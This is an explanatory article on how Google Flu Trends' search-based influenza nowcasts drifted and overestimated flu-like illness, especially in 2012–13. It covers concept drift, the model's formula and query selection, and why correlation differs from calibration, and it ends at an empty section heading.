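# Google Flu Trends' overestimation of influenza and the problem of concept drift in deployed predictors

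## What Google Flu Trends did and what concept drift means

Google Flu Trends (GFT) was a public website that used Google searches to estimate the current week's level of flu-like illness in the United States. It ran from November 2008 to August 2015. After some good seasons and a bad miss in 2009, its estimates were persistently too high, exceeding the official figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from late August 2011. *Google Disease Trends*, a paper from Google by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, reports that in mid-January 2013 GFT estimated flu-like illness at 10.56% of doctor visits, when the official figure was 4.52%.

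Google had not changed the formula since September 2009, but the relation between searching for flu and seeing a doctor for it had changed since then. Machine-learning researchers call such a change concept drift, and it can happen to any predictor that stays in service for long. GFT is instructive because the overestimation went on for two years even though the right answer for each week appeared on a public website within days.

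### The target, and the wait for it

GFT estimated the percentage of doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness (ILI), not the number of influenza infections. For the 2012–13 season, the *Overview of Influenza Surveillance in the United States* from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) defined ILI as a temperature of at least 100°F (37.8°C) with a cough or sore throat and no known cause other than influenza. Because this definition relies on symptoms rather than a laboratory test, the count includes some people with other viruses. It also leaves out everyone who doesn't see a doctor.

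The percentages come from ILINet, a network of clinics and practices that report to CDC. In early 2013 it had more than 2,700 members. About 1,800 of them reported in a given week, each sending the number of patients seen and the number with ILI. CDC weighted the results by state population and compared the national figure with a baseline of 2.2%, which it had set two standard deviations above the average for weeks with little flu.

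ILINet is usually said to run one to two weeks behind because its counts take time to collect and publish. For the week of Sunday 13 to Saturday 19 January 2013, clinics had until Tuesday the 22nd to send their counts, and the percentage came out on Friday the 25th. On Thursday the 24th, the newest official figure was still for the week that had ended on 12 January, twelve days earlier.

Friday's figure was not final either, because some clinics report late. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, note that the percentage for a week settles no sooner than two or three weeks after it ends, with occasional revisions months later. For the same January week, Winstein (2013), in *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, used the data available on 26 January and found a gap of 6.3 percentage points between GFT and ILINet. Copeland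 and colleagues, writing later, give 6.04. GFT's weekly estimates were final once the week was over, so the gap presumably shrank because late reports raised the official figure.

In machine learning, the true value of an outcome is called its label, and the time between a prediction and the arrival of its label is the label delay. GFT's labels came from ILINet a week or so late, on a fixed schedule, and every week eventually got one. This is mild compared with some other prediction problems. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, Prati and de Faria (2026) mention card fraud, where confirmation can take weeks, and lending, where the lender learns who repays only among the applicants it accepted.

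A nowcast estimates a present quantity before its official figure exists, and GFT was built to produce one for flu. It added up the share of all Google searches that went to a few dozen flu-related queries and converted the sum into an ILI percentage, using a formula fitted to past ILINet data. Computers did this daily, without waiting for clinics to report. According to Copeland and colleagues, officials wanted estimates of current flu to help them decide how to stock and distribute vaccine and what to tell the public. Stefansen (2014) points out in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine* that some countries have no official flu tracking, so a nowcast from searches might be the only figure available there.

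### Launch, revisions and closure

Google launched Google Flu Trends on 11 November 2008. In its announcement the next day, *How we help track flu trends* (2008), Google said it hoped health professionals and the public would use the service to prepare for the flu season. The first model used 45 queries.

Google first revised the model on 24 September 2009, a few months into the H1N1 "swine flu" pandemic, during which the original model's estimates had been too low. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) report in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, a joint evaluation by Google and CDC staff, that the new model used about 160 queries and that its training data included the first months of the pandemic. They present it as one of a series of annual updates, but Copeland and colleagues acknowledge that Google then left the model unchanged because it did well in the following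 seasons. The model in use in January 2013 was therefore more than three years old.

In October 2013 Google announced a model retrained by the original method. According to a company statement quoted in eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches*, the model applied to estimates from 1 August of that year. Until 2014, GFT used official data only to fit the model before a season began. A more substantial revision, which Stefansen announced on 31 October 2014, also used CDC's figures during the season.

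It ran for one season. Google closed the public site on 20 August 2015 with a short post, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015). The company would instead pass its search data to research partners, including Columbia University's school of public health and the CDC's influenza division, and keep the old estimates available for download. GFT was by then active in 29 countries (Duclos, *Algorithmic futures*, 2019). Google gave no reason for closing it, though Kandula and Shaman think the well-publicised overestimates may have contributed.

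The archived estimates form a continuous series, but because of the revisions, the seasons up to 2012–13, the 2013–14 season and the 2014–15 season come from different models. An average error across the whole series therefore doesn't measure the accuracy of any one model.

### What can drift

Write X for what a predictor takes in and Y for the outcome it should predict. In GFT's case X is the query fraction, meaning flu-related searches in a place and week divided by all searches there that week, and Y is the ILI percentage. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives how often each combination of the two turns up. In the standard survey of the field, Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift between two times as any difference between the joint distributions at those times. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

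P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

where P(Y|X) is the distribution of the outcome for a given input. Different factors can move, and the right response depends on which.

Suppose a hard winter brings more weeks than usual with a high query fraction, and doctor visits rise in step, so that a given query fraction still corresponds to the same ILI percentage as before. This is covariate shift, because P(X) has changed but P(Y|X) has not. The old formula remains right, at least within the range of inputs it was fitted on.

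A change in P(Y) is easier to see with individual patients. Suppose a clinic labels as flu everyone who has both fever and cough, and that 80% of patients with flu have both symptoms, as do 10% of the others. When 5% of patients have flu, 1,000 patients yield 40 correct flags and 95 false ones, so about 30% of flagged patients have flu. In an epidemic, when 30% of patients have flu, the same rule yields 240 correct flags and 70 false ones, so about 77% of flagged patients have it. This is label shift, because flu has become more common but still produces the same symptoms. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), whose motivating case is a pneumonia outbreak, presents a method for estimating the change in prevalence from the classifier's outputs, without new labels.

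The clinic example also shows that the three kinds of drift can overlap, because P(Y|X) changed too, from 30% to 77%. P(X|Y), the probability of the symptoms given the disease, stayed the same. Prati and de Faria therefore recommend monitoring recall (the share of flu cases that the rule catches) and specificity (the share of other patients it does not flag), which stay at 80% and 90% in the example. Accuracy drops from 89.5% to 87%, so an alarm based on accuracy could go off even though the rule works as well as before.

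Concept drift in the strict sense is a change in P(Y|X) that comes from the relation itself, so the same input now goes with a different outcome. This happened to GFT in 2009. Cook and colleagues found that during the pandemic people searched less than before for complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, relative to the number of ILI visits. A given query fraction therefore corresponded to more illness than GFT's formula estimated. The relation can also change when the outcome is redefined. CDC's *U.S. Influenza Surveillance* states that since the 2021–22 season the definition of ILI no longer excludes patients with a known cause other than influenza. If GFT had still been running, this change could have altered the correct estimates even if people's searches had stayed the same.

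Researchers do not agree on the terms. Gama and colleagues call a change in P(Y|X) "real" concept drift and a change in P(X) "virtual" drift, and they list several conflicting uses of "virtual" drift. In *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) call a change in P(Y|X) "distributional shift". *Drift Happens* (2026) uses the least confusing definition, in which concept drift means only a change in P(Y|X).

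Barboza and colleagues prefer to classify drift by its cause, because different causes can look similar in the data but need different fixes. They call drift latent when it starts in a variable that the model has no access to. This describes GFT well. Illness leads people both to search and to see doctors, while news about flu leads people to search whether or not they are ill. If news coverage grows, the same query fraction corresponds to fewer visits, even though sick people search and see doctors just as they did before. GFT's only input was the query fraction, and a rise caused by worry looks the same as one caused by influenza.

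Operators can look for covariate shift immediately because it changes the inputs. Concept drift may leave the inputs unchanged or, as with the news, change them in a way that has an ordinary explanation. Gama and colleagues observe that techniques for handling concept drift typically rely on feedback about how accurate the predictions were, which requires labels. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, a recent survey by Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), measures a detector by the time from the start of a drift to the alarm. For a detector that compares predictions with outcomes, that time is at least as long as the label delay, which was about a week with ILINet.

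Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. In sudden drift, a new relation replaces the old one all at once, as might happen if a search engine began overnight to suggest flu-related queries to its users. In gradual drift, the two relations coexist for a while before the new one replaces the old, as when more and more people describe their symptoms in new words. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes this from incremental drift, which passes through intermediate states with no clear boundary between old and new. In recurring drift, an earlier relation returns. Flu searches may well drift this way with the seasons, since Cook and colleagues suspect that people who fall ill in summer use different search terms from those who fall ill in winter.

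A one-off disturbance is not drift, and a model that adapts to it will get worse. When Cook and colleagues scored GFT for 2009, they left out two weeks around the beginning of May, when media attention to the new virus was enormous. In the first week of a change, an operator may be unable to tell whether it will last.

### Correlation and calibration

Whether anyone notices drift depends on whether they measure correlation or calibration, which are easy to confuse. Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall together with the truth. Calibration, for a quantity such as the ILI percentage, means that predictions match the truth in level, so when the prediction is 4%, the true value should be about 4%. Five weeks of invented data are enough to show the difference.

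| Week | True ILI % | Predictor A | Predictor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Correlation with truth | | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Root mean square error | | 3.0 | 0.6 |

Predictor A predicts double the true value every week, yet its correlation with the truth is perfect. The correlation coefficient is the covariance of the two series divided by the product of their standard deviations. Doubling one series doubles both the covariance and that series' standard deviation, so the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every prediction changes neither. Correlation therefore does not reveal errors that multiply the truth by a positive number or add a fixed amount to it, which are the most common ways for predictions to be too high or too low overall.

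Predictor B is erratic and misses the dip in week 5 by a full point. Its correlation is clearly worse than A's, but its root mean square error (the square root of the average squared error, in percentage points) is about a fifth as large. B also puts every week on the correct side of the 2.2% baseline for 2012–13, while A shows raised flu activity in weeks 1 and 2, when there was none. A's one advantage is that someone who knows about the doubling can halve its output to get a perfect predictor, whereas B has no such easy correction.

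Cook and colleagues report that the original GFT model's correlation with ILINet was 0.906 before the 2009 pandemic and 0.912 during the pandemic months of that year. Over the same two periods, its root mean square error rose from 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points, a loss of accuracy that the correlation did not reflect. The estimates still rose and fell with the epidemic, but on that occasion they were too low.

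## How the model was built and what it assumed would stay fixed

*Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) describes the original GFT model. Five of the six authors worked at Google and the sixth at the CDC. Their final formula has only one input, and most of the work went into deciding which searches to count.

### Choosing the queries

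The team started with logs of hundreds of billions of Google searches from 2003 to 2008. They took the 50 million most common queries in the United States, on any subject, and calculated each query's weekly share of all searches in each state. A query meant an exact string of words, so "indications of flu" and "flu indications" counted as separate queries.

The target was the ILI percentage that CDC published for each of nine regions. CDC gave no figures outside the flu season, so the team left those weeks out. They built the model on 128 weeks per region between September 2003 and March 2007 and set aside 42 later weeks for a final test.

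The researchers then tested each of 50 million queries on its own as a predictor of influenza-like illness in each of nine regions, which took 450 million models. In each region, they split the 128 weeks into four groups of 32, fitted the model to three of the groups and correlated its estimates with the CDC's figures for the fourth. They repeated this with each group held out in turn, which gave four correlations per region, or 36 per query.

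The researchers combined each query's 36 correlations into one score by applying Fisher's Z-transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), to each correlation r and taking the mean. The transformation stretches the scale near 1, where good correlations bunch together. A rise from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 0.36 to z, while a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 adds 0.81. Scoring over nine regions also made chance matches rarer, since a query that happened to follow flu in one region would have to follow it in the other eight to score well.

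To decide how many of the top queries to keep, the team added up the query fractions of the top two, three, four and so on, and checked how well each sum estimated ILI in weeks not used to fit the model. The sum of the top 45 did best. Performance fell steeply once the sum included query 81, "oscar nominations".

All 45 queries were related to flu or a related illness, although the selection procedure used no medical knowledge. Of the next 55 queries in the ranking, 19 had nothing to do with flu, and these made up more than half of the search volume of the 55. Some were about high school basketball, which Americans play during flu season. In the published account, the basketball queries were left out because they ranked too low, though some later critics thought Google had removed them by hand.

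### The formula

The sum of the 45 query fractions is the model's only input, Q. If P is the share of doctor visits that are for ILI, the model is

logit(P) = β₀ + β₁ · logit(Q) + ε

where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is the logarithm of the odds, β₀ is the intercept, β₁ is the slope and ε is the error. This is how the authors' manuscript has it. The version printed in *Nature* leaves out β₀, which would force the line through the point where half of all searches and half of all doctor visits are about flu. The working model very probably had an intercept, because Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015), in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*, a paper with co-authors from Google's Flu Trends team, also include one when they restate it.

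Ginsberg and colleagues estimated the slope once, from 1,152 data points pooled across all nine regions (128 weeks each). Over those weeks, the model's estimates had a mean correlation of 0.90 with CDC's figures, ranging from 0.80 to 0.96 by region. On the 42 weeks they had set aside, from March 2007 to May 2008, the mean correlation was 0.97 and the lowest was 0.92. Estimates for Utah had a correlation of 0.90 with the state's own figures, which had not been used to fit the model.

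They had also tried preliminary versions of the model during the 2007–08 season, sending CDC their estimates every week. On 3 March 2008, the estimates indicated that flu in the Mid-Atlantic states had already peaked, in week 8, which CDC's data later confirmed.

This was good evidence that the model could follow an ordinary flu season a week or two ahead of the official figures, but it was weaker than 378 test points (42 weeks in each of nine regions) might suggest. The 42 weeks covered only the end of one season and the whole of the next, and flu rises and falls at roughly the same time in most regions, so the test was close to a single trial. The model also did better on the test data than on the data used to build it, which is unusual and probably means that 2007–08 was an easy winter to match. Because the test measured only correlation, it could not show whether the model's estimates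 were consistently too high or too low.

### What had to stay fixed

Taking exponentials of both sides, and leaving out the error term, turns the formula into one about odds:

P/(1 − P) = e^β₀ · (Q/(1 − Q))^β₁

Suppose people search for flu k times as often, while the number who are ill and see a doctor stays the same. Q then becomes kQ. Because flu searches are a tiny share of all searches, 1 − Q hardly changes, and the odds of Q multiply by about k. The estimated odds of ILI therefore multiply by about k to the power β₁.

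For example, if k = 2 and the slope is 1 (a round number chosen for easy arithmetic, not Google's fitted value), the estimated odds double. If the true ILI percentage is 4%, the odds rise from 0.0417 to 0.0833, and the model's estimate is 7.7%. The estimate would be 6.8% with a slope of 0.8 and 8.7% with a slope of 1.2. The formula has no term to correct this error, so it lasts as long as the extra searching does.

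Searches unrelated to flu can also change k, because the denominator of the query fraction counts all searches. If people make the same number of flu searches but 25% more searches about everything else, k is about 0.8, and with a slope of 1, the estimate for a true 4% falls to about 3.2%. Dividing by all searches corrects for growth in Google use only if the mix of searches stays the same.

Using a single slope meant assuming that a given proportional rise in the odds of a flu search always signalled the same proportional rise in the odds of a doctor's visit for ILI, across regions and months, and in pandemics as well as mild seasons.

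The model also counted every search equally, regardless of its wording. It had no coefficients for individual queries, which later models introduced, so a query's influence depended on its popularity. According to the table of topics in Ginsberg and colleagues' paper, one query about a related disease supplied about 13% of the volume of the 45 queries, more than all nine queries about flu symptoms together. If a query supplies a share s of the total and its volume multiplies by m while the other queries' volumes stay the same, the total multiplies by 1 + s(m − 1). For example, if a query with a quarter of the volume triples, the total rises by half.

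Lampos and colleagues found a similar case when they rebuilt the GFT model on their own query data. The rebuilt model greatly overestimated flu during 21 weeks of the 2011–12 season. Over those weeks, the query "rsv" (respiratory syncytial virus, a different infection) supplied an average of 24.5% of the signal, and "flu symptoms" supplied 17.5%. The rebuilt model used 66 queries, which may not match Google's list, but it combined them in the same way.

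The list of queries was also frozen. Santillana, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *What Can Digital Disease Detection Learn from (an External Revision to) Google*, object that the model assumed that queries that predict ILI now will predict it equally well years later, although the language of search changes. Matching exact strings makes this worse, because if people come to prefer a different wording, their searches can move from a string on the list to one that is not on it, and Q falls with no change in illness. *Forecasting infectious disease prevalence with associated uncertainty using neural networks* (2024) points out that the selection also ignored what a query meant. A query got onto the list because of the shape of its curve.

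The formula does not use recent CDC data. If GFT's estimates had been double the official figures for ten weeks in a row, its estimate for the eleventh week would have been the same as if the previous ten had been accurate. Google could correct the model only by building a new one. *Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) uses GFT to test a method for deciding when refitting a model is worthwhile. It concludes that Google should have refitted GFT some time in 2008–2009, and definitely before 2011.

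Ginsberg and colleagues acknowledged part of this problem, writing that in a pandemic "panic and concern among healthy individuals" might cause a surge in flu searches and exaggerated estimates, and that the recall of a popular cold remedy could set off a false alert. When GFT launched, the *New York Times* printed one of the model's actual queries as an example, and Copeland and colleagues report that traffic on it rose at once, a small instance of the same problem. Google kept the list secret from then on to protect the estimates, so nobody outside the company could check which queries the estimates depended on.

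### The 2009 pandemic

GFT's first large error was to underestimate both waves of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic. The virus reached the United States in April and caused a small wave in spring and summer, then a large one in autumn. Cook and colleagues put the average shortfall at 1.4 percentage points, more than five times the model's average error over the six previous seasons.

In the first wave, from late March to the beginning of August, the correlation between the original model and ILINet was 0.29. It recovered to 0.92 in the second wave, but the root mean square error grew from 0.8 to 2.3 percentage points. The correlation was higher because ILI rose much further in autumn and the estimates rose with it, but they remained too low. According to Santillana and colleagues, the official figure peaked at 7.7% in October, when the original model gave 4.3%. With a slope of 1, the model would produce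 this gap if people made a little over half the searches that so much illness used to prompt. Few visitors saw the 4.3% estimate, because Google had put a revised model on the site in late September.

Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, measured the first wave differently. They estimated what each week's ILI percentage would have been without an epidemic and added up the excess over that baseline. The total was 10.3 percentage points in ILINet and 0.3 in GFT, so GFT recorded about 3% of the wave. In New York City, where the spring outbreak was the worst of the decade, ILI peaked at 14.3% of emergency department visits, while GFT's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

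Oddly, the same paper reports a national correlation of about 0.95 (R² = 0.91) for this wave. Olson and colleagues started their series four weeks later than Cook and colleagues and included the two weeks of heavy media attention around the beginning of May, which Cook and colleagues left out. In one of those weeks, doctor visits for ILI spiked across much of the country, and searches very likely spiked too. A couple of such points can determine the correlation in a short series that is otherwise nearly flat. Both papers found that the model's estimates were far too low.

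Published assessments disagree about how well GFT performed during the 2009 pandemic. Olson and colleagues say that it completely missed the first wave. Cook and colleagues conclude, based on correlations over the whole period, that both the original and the revised model "performed well prior to and during" the pandemic. Copeland and colleagues later wrote of GFT "slightly underestimating" it. For a health official in May 2009, Olson and colleagues' description is the most accurate.

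The fall in searches for complications of flu hurt the original model so much because nearly half of its search volume was for complications or their symptoms. Only 2% came from queries containing the word "flu". When Cook and colleagues built separate models from single queries, the model for "symptoms of flu" kept tracking ILINet closely through the pandemic, while those for "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" fell well below it.

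The season may also have mattered, because the team had left out every week outside the normal flu season, so the model had no training data for most of the months in which the first wave fell. There is also some evidence that people with mild symptoms went to the doctor more readily in the first weeks of the pandemic, which may have raised the ILI percentage a little without any rise in searches.

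Only 11 of the revised model's 160 or so queries came from the old list. Those 11 had made up 11% of the old model's volume and now made up half of the new one's. Cook and colleagues sorted the queries of both models by topic:

| Topic | Example | Share of volume, original model | Share of volume, revised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza complication | pnumonia (a common misspelling) | 42% | 6% |
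| Symptoms of a complication | symptoms of bronchitis | 6% | 11% |
| Specific flu symptom | fever | 6% | 39% |
| General flu symptoms | early signs of the flu | 2% | 30% |
| Term for influenza | influenza a | under 1% | 3% |
| Cold or flu remedy | robitussin | 12% | 4% |
| Antibiotic | amoxicillin | 12% | 0% |
| Related disease | strep throat | 16% | under 1% |

Queries about flu symptoms went from 8% of the volume to 69%. Google had also considered rarer queries, but Cook and colleagues say the method was basically unchanged. Santillana and colleagues dispute that, arguing that Google removed queries about complications and general interest in flu based on the researchers' opinion rather than evidence. If so, Google did not remove them all, since queries about complications and their symptoms still made up 17% of the volume.

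The model did not include "swine flu", an obvious candidate. Millions of people had a new reason to search for it in 2009, but the method chose queries by how well they had tracked ILI in earlier seasons, and "swine flu" had no such record. Any word that a new epidemic brings into use has the same problem.

The revised model's correlation with ILINet in the first wave was 0.945, but this is little evidence of its quality because Google had fitted the model to those weeks. The autumn wave was a fairer test, since most of it came after the training data ended. The correlation in that wave was 0.985, and the root mean square error was 0.7 percentage points, less than a third of the original model's. However, Olson and colleagues found that the new estimates for New York City rose and peaked three weeks before the emergency department figures did.

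Google then replaced the past estimates on the public site with those from the new model. Anyone who downloaded the series after September 2009 saw a curve that followed the spring wave well, although the live service had missed it.

### Flu detector or winter detector

Critics later described the original model as "part flu detector, part winter detector" because it was built by selecting from 50 million candidate queries to fit only 1,152 data points. With so many candidates and so few data points, some queries will match the flu curve without having anything to do with flu. A model that fits the peculiarities of its training data in this way is overfitted, and it does badly once those peculiarities are gone.

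The 1,152 points overstate how much there was to match. Neighbouring weeks resemble each other and the regions move largely together, so a query in effect only had to rise and fall with four winters.

Health departments that already tracked flu through emergency room records made an early version of the charge. In *Searching for better flu surveillance?*, Olson, Baer and colleagues suggested that Google might have fitted its model too closely to the peak of the season and to the weeks without flu, making it less accurate in the early weeks, when a warning is most useful. They noted that in Thanksgiving week, GFT's estimates fell while the share of patients with ILI rose. The GFT team replied that people search differently in a holiday week and that their "simple univariate model" did not account for the time of year. Leaving out that week, as the team proposed, removed the dip, but the correlations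 for the following weeks remained lower than those of the emergency room data.

Google's general answer to the charge of overfitting was to point to the season it had held out. Cook and colleagues argue that the model did about as well on that season as on the ones used to fit it, which suggests that it was not overfitted. This is a strong reply to the concern that queries matched by pure luck, because there is no reason to expect a query that followed flu through four winters by accident to follow it through a fifth.

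Testing the model on a held-out season can miss queries that only follow the calendar. Searches for "high school basketball" track flu because both come in winter, so the query would pass such a test as long as flu arrived at the usual time. Only an outbreak at another time of year can reveal that the query doesn't track flu itself, and Cook and colleagues acknowledge that the data used to build and test the original model included no such outbreak.

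Search queries can match flu data without being about flu, and this problem is easy to reproduce with Google Correlate, a public tool Google later released for finding the queries that best match any series a user uploads. *Google Correlate Whitepaper* (Mohebbi, Vanderkam and colleagues, 2011) presents the tool as a way to choose queries without prior knowledge of the subject, and uses influenza as one of its examples. In *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation*, Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues (2017) gave it US flu data from June 2004 to March 2009. Of the 100 queries it returned, 21 were related to flu. Many of the others were about baseball's spring training, basketball or spring break.

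Ginsberg and colleagues found 19 unrelated queries in their top 100, compared with 79 from Google Correlate. The comparison is rough because the data and the weeks differ, but Google Correlate matched queries to one national series, while the GFT team scored each query on nine regional ones. The regional scoring probably excluded many unrelated queries, such as those about baseball.

Hansen and colleagues also tried to separate flu from the regular winter pattern. They calculated the average ILI level for each week of the year, subtracted it from the actual level, and ranked the same 100 queries by how well they matched the remainder. Queries that only followed the seasons would not match it, because the subtraction had removed the seasonal pattern. In the new ranking, 19 of the top 21 queries were about flu.

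In predictions by Hansen and colleagues, the most accurate models that also used past figures for influenza-like illness relied on queries chosen for matching the seasonal pattern, and only three of the best five queries were about flu. Queries about winter can improve the estimates in normal years, and an operator who judges a model by its average error will be inclined to keep them. Hansen and colleagues expect such models to do much worse when flu departs from its usual season.

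The original GFT model tracked winter chest infections in general as well as flu. Its 45 queries included no unrelated winter topics such as basketball, but they did include searches for bronchitis, pneumonia and antibiotics. These had matched flu so well partly because flu had always come at the same time of year, and no one could tell from regular winter outbreaks how much of the match came from flu and how much from the season. The revised model relied far more on searches for the names of flu symptoms, which tied it more closely to flu, and perhaps also to anything that made healthy people look up those symptoms.

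## How large the overestimation was

The revised model made its worst errors in its fourth winter, 2012–13. Copeland and colleagues published a table of the official figures and GFT's estimates for five weeks around the peak. The table misprints the second date as 30 December 2013. The differences and ratios below are calculated from their numbers.

| Week starting | CDC, ILI % | GFT, ILI % | Difference, points | GFT ÷ CDC |
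|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 1.83 | 1.3 |
| 30 December 2012 | 4.65 | 8.62 | 3.97 | 1.9 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 5.78 | 2.3 |
| 13 January 2013 | 4.52 | 10.56 | 6.04 | 2.3 |
| 20 January 2013 | 4.22 | 9.41 | 5.19 | 2.2 |

Over the five weeks, GFT's estimates averaged 9.3% and the official figures averaged 4.8%. After Christmas, the official figure fell by 1.4 percentage points in a week, while GFT's estimate rose by 0.7 points and kept rising until the middle of January.

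The holiday accounts for some of this. People put off routine appointments at Christmas, so patients with ILI make up a larger share of visits even if their number doesn't rise, and the ratio of 1.3 for that week probably understates GFT's overestimation. But flu does seem to have peaked then. In *Influenza Activity*, a CDC report on the season, Blanton, Epperson and colleagues (2013) found that the share of laboratory specimens testing positive for influenza was highest in the same week, at 38.1%.

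All five of GFT's estimates were also higher than any seasonal peak in the official record. According to Blanton and colleagues, the ILI percentage in the peak week of each season from 1997–98 to 2011–12 ranged from 2.4% to 7.7%, with the highest value during the 2009 pandemic. Older people were hospitalised that winter at the highest rate since CDC began collecting that figure in 2005–06, but GFT was meant to estimate the share of doctor visits, which peaked at 6.1%.

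Olson and colleagues measured the whole epidemic, not just its peak, by adding up the weekly excess over a baseline, as they had for 2009.

| | Official peak, % | GFT peak, % | Official excess, points | GFT excess, points | Ratio of excess, 2012–13 | Ratio of excess, autumn 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 6.1 | 10.6 | 27.3 | 73.2 | 2.68 | 0.74 |
| Mid-Atlantic | 5.7 | 13.0 | 34.3 | 71.4 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
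| New York City | 5.9 | 12.7 | 26.3 | 77.9 | 2.96 | 0.92 |

The national ratio of 2.68 is higher than any of the weekly ratios in Google's table because Olson and colleagues subtracted a baseline from both figures, which raises the ratio of the larger to the smaller. If we take 2.2% as a stand-in for the baseline in the week of 13 January, the official figure exceeds it by 2.32 points and GFT's by 8.36, so that week's ratio rises from 2.3 to 3.6. The ratio then measures the error in the size of the epidemic instead of the error in the share of doctor visits.

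New York City's data came from emergency departments, so a fault in ILINet is unlikely to have produced the gap. Google fitted the model to a slightly different quantity from the emergency department percentage, which could have distorted the comparison. But the same comparison gave a ratio of 0.92 in autumn 2009, so a difference in scale can't explain much of the 2.96 ratio.

Copeland and colleagues write that they judged GFT mainly on whether it got the start and the peak of the season right, and only secondarily on the number of cases. GFT did badly by that standard too. Olson and colleagues counted a season as started once ILI stayed above an epidemic threshold. Nationally, GFT's estimates met that criterion in late September, eight weeks before the official data did, and peaked three weeks late. In New York City, GFT had the right peak week but started the season eleven weeks early.

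### When the trouble began

Copeland and colleagues present the 2012–13 season as a break from a good record. They report that from GFT's launch until that season, its mean absolute error was 0.30 percentage points. The largest error they report was 1.13 points, in the week of 1 January 2012, when GFT estimated 2.86% and the official figure was 1.74%. They probably calculated these errors from the series in which Google had replaced the original model's estimates. The original model made a slightly larger error in the spring of 2009, when its estimates never exceeded 1.5% and the official figure reached 2.7%.

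GFT's estimate was 1.13 points too high for a week at the start of 2012 and 6.04 points too high for a week a year later. The first error was about 19% as large as the second in absolute terms, but about half as large as a proportion of the true value (64% against 133%). *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) argues that Google was using the wrong measure, absolute error, which is the estimate minus the truth and tends to be large when there is a lot of flu.

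The model's formula is a reason to prefer proportional error here. Extra searching multiplies the estimated odds of ILI, so the same change in behaviour causes a small absolute error in a mild winter and a large one in a severe winter. If GFT had been 64% too high in the week of 6 January 2013, as it had been a year before, the error would have been 2.8 points. The actual error was 5.8 points, so nearly half of it would have occurred even if the model had got no worse since the previous winter.

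Proportional error can also exaggerate small errors. When ILI is at 1% in summer, an error of half a percentage point counts as 50%, though hardly anyone would act differently because of it. The January 2012 error was more serious because the official figure was below the 2.2% baseline that CDC used the following season, while GFT's estimate was above it. Olson and colleagues found that GFT crossed their epidemic threshold in the last week of December 2011, while the official data did not cross it until late February.

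How large GFT's error appears in each season depends heavily on the measure used. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) compares GFT with a naive baseline that repeats the previous week's official figure. It reports GFT's errors as multiples of the baseline's, so multiplying each multiple by the corresponding baseline error gives GFT's own error for each October-to-May season.

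| Season | Root mean square error, points | Mean absolute error, % of the official figure | Root mean square error ÷ naive baseline's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.38 | 15% | 1.1 |
| 2011–12 | 0.49 | 28% | 3.0 |
| 2012–13 | 2.22 | 60% | 4.5 |
| 2013–14 | 0.35 | 7% | 1.0 |
| 2014–15 | 0.33 | 9% | 0.7 |

GFT's trouble had started by the winter of 2011–12 at the latest, a year before it made the news. In the first column, GFT looks only a little worse than usual in 2011–12 and then fails suddenly. In the second, its error nearly doubles in 2011–12 and then doubles again. In the third, most of the deterioration has already happened by 2011–12. The third column exaggerates somewhat, because ILI changed so little from week to week that winter that the baseline, which repeats the last figure, had half the error of the year before. Even so, GFT's own error rose in a winter that was easier to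 predict.

GFT's estimates were also consistently too high. Lazer and colleagues found that GFT overestimated in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011 to 1 September 2013. If overestimates and underestimates had been equally likely, the expected number would have been 54. However, Lazer and colleagues presumably chose the starting date because the run of high estimates begins there, and their count treats a miss of a tenth of a point the same as a miss of six points.

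Lazer and colleagues found that the weekly errors were autocorrelated, meaning that one week's error helped to predict the next week's. The errors also varied with the time of year. Overestimates in 100 out of 108 weeks are therefore less surprising than they would be if the weeks were independent. But these errors are a more serious failing than random errors of the same size, because the operator could have predicted and reduced them.

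In *Week 1 Influenza Forecast for the 2012-2013 U.S. Season*, Shaman, Karspeck and Lipsitch (2013) observed part of the overestimation as it happened. They were using GFT's estimates in weekly forecasts of outbreaks in American cities, and several of the forecasts had put the peak too early. They suspected several causes, including a bias in GFT, and compared its estimates with CDC's figures in each region from October to Christmas week.

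Until Christmas 2012, GFT was a little high in most regions. The gap in percentage points between its estimates and CDC's figures had widened in the preceding weeks, in one region by a factor of four, but the ratio between them had not changed much. The first posted version of this analysis showed a much more serious bias because one author had mistaken CDC's raw counts for rates. The national ratio then rose from 1.3 in Christmas week to 2.3 two weeks later. The proportional error therefore seems to have been fairly steady until Christmas, producing larger absolute errors as flu spread, and then to have increased sharply. The increase was probably a little less abrupt than it appears, since the holiday had raised CDC's figure for Christmas week.

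### Comparison with CDC's first figures

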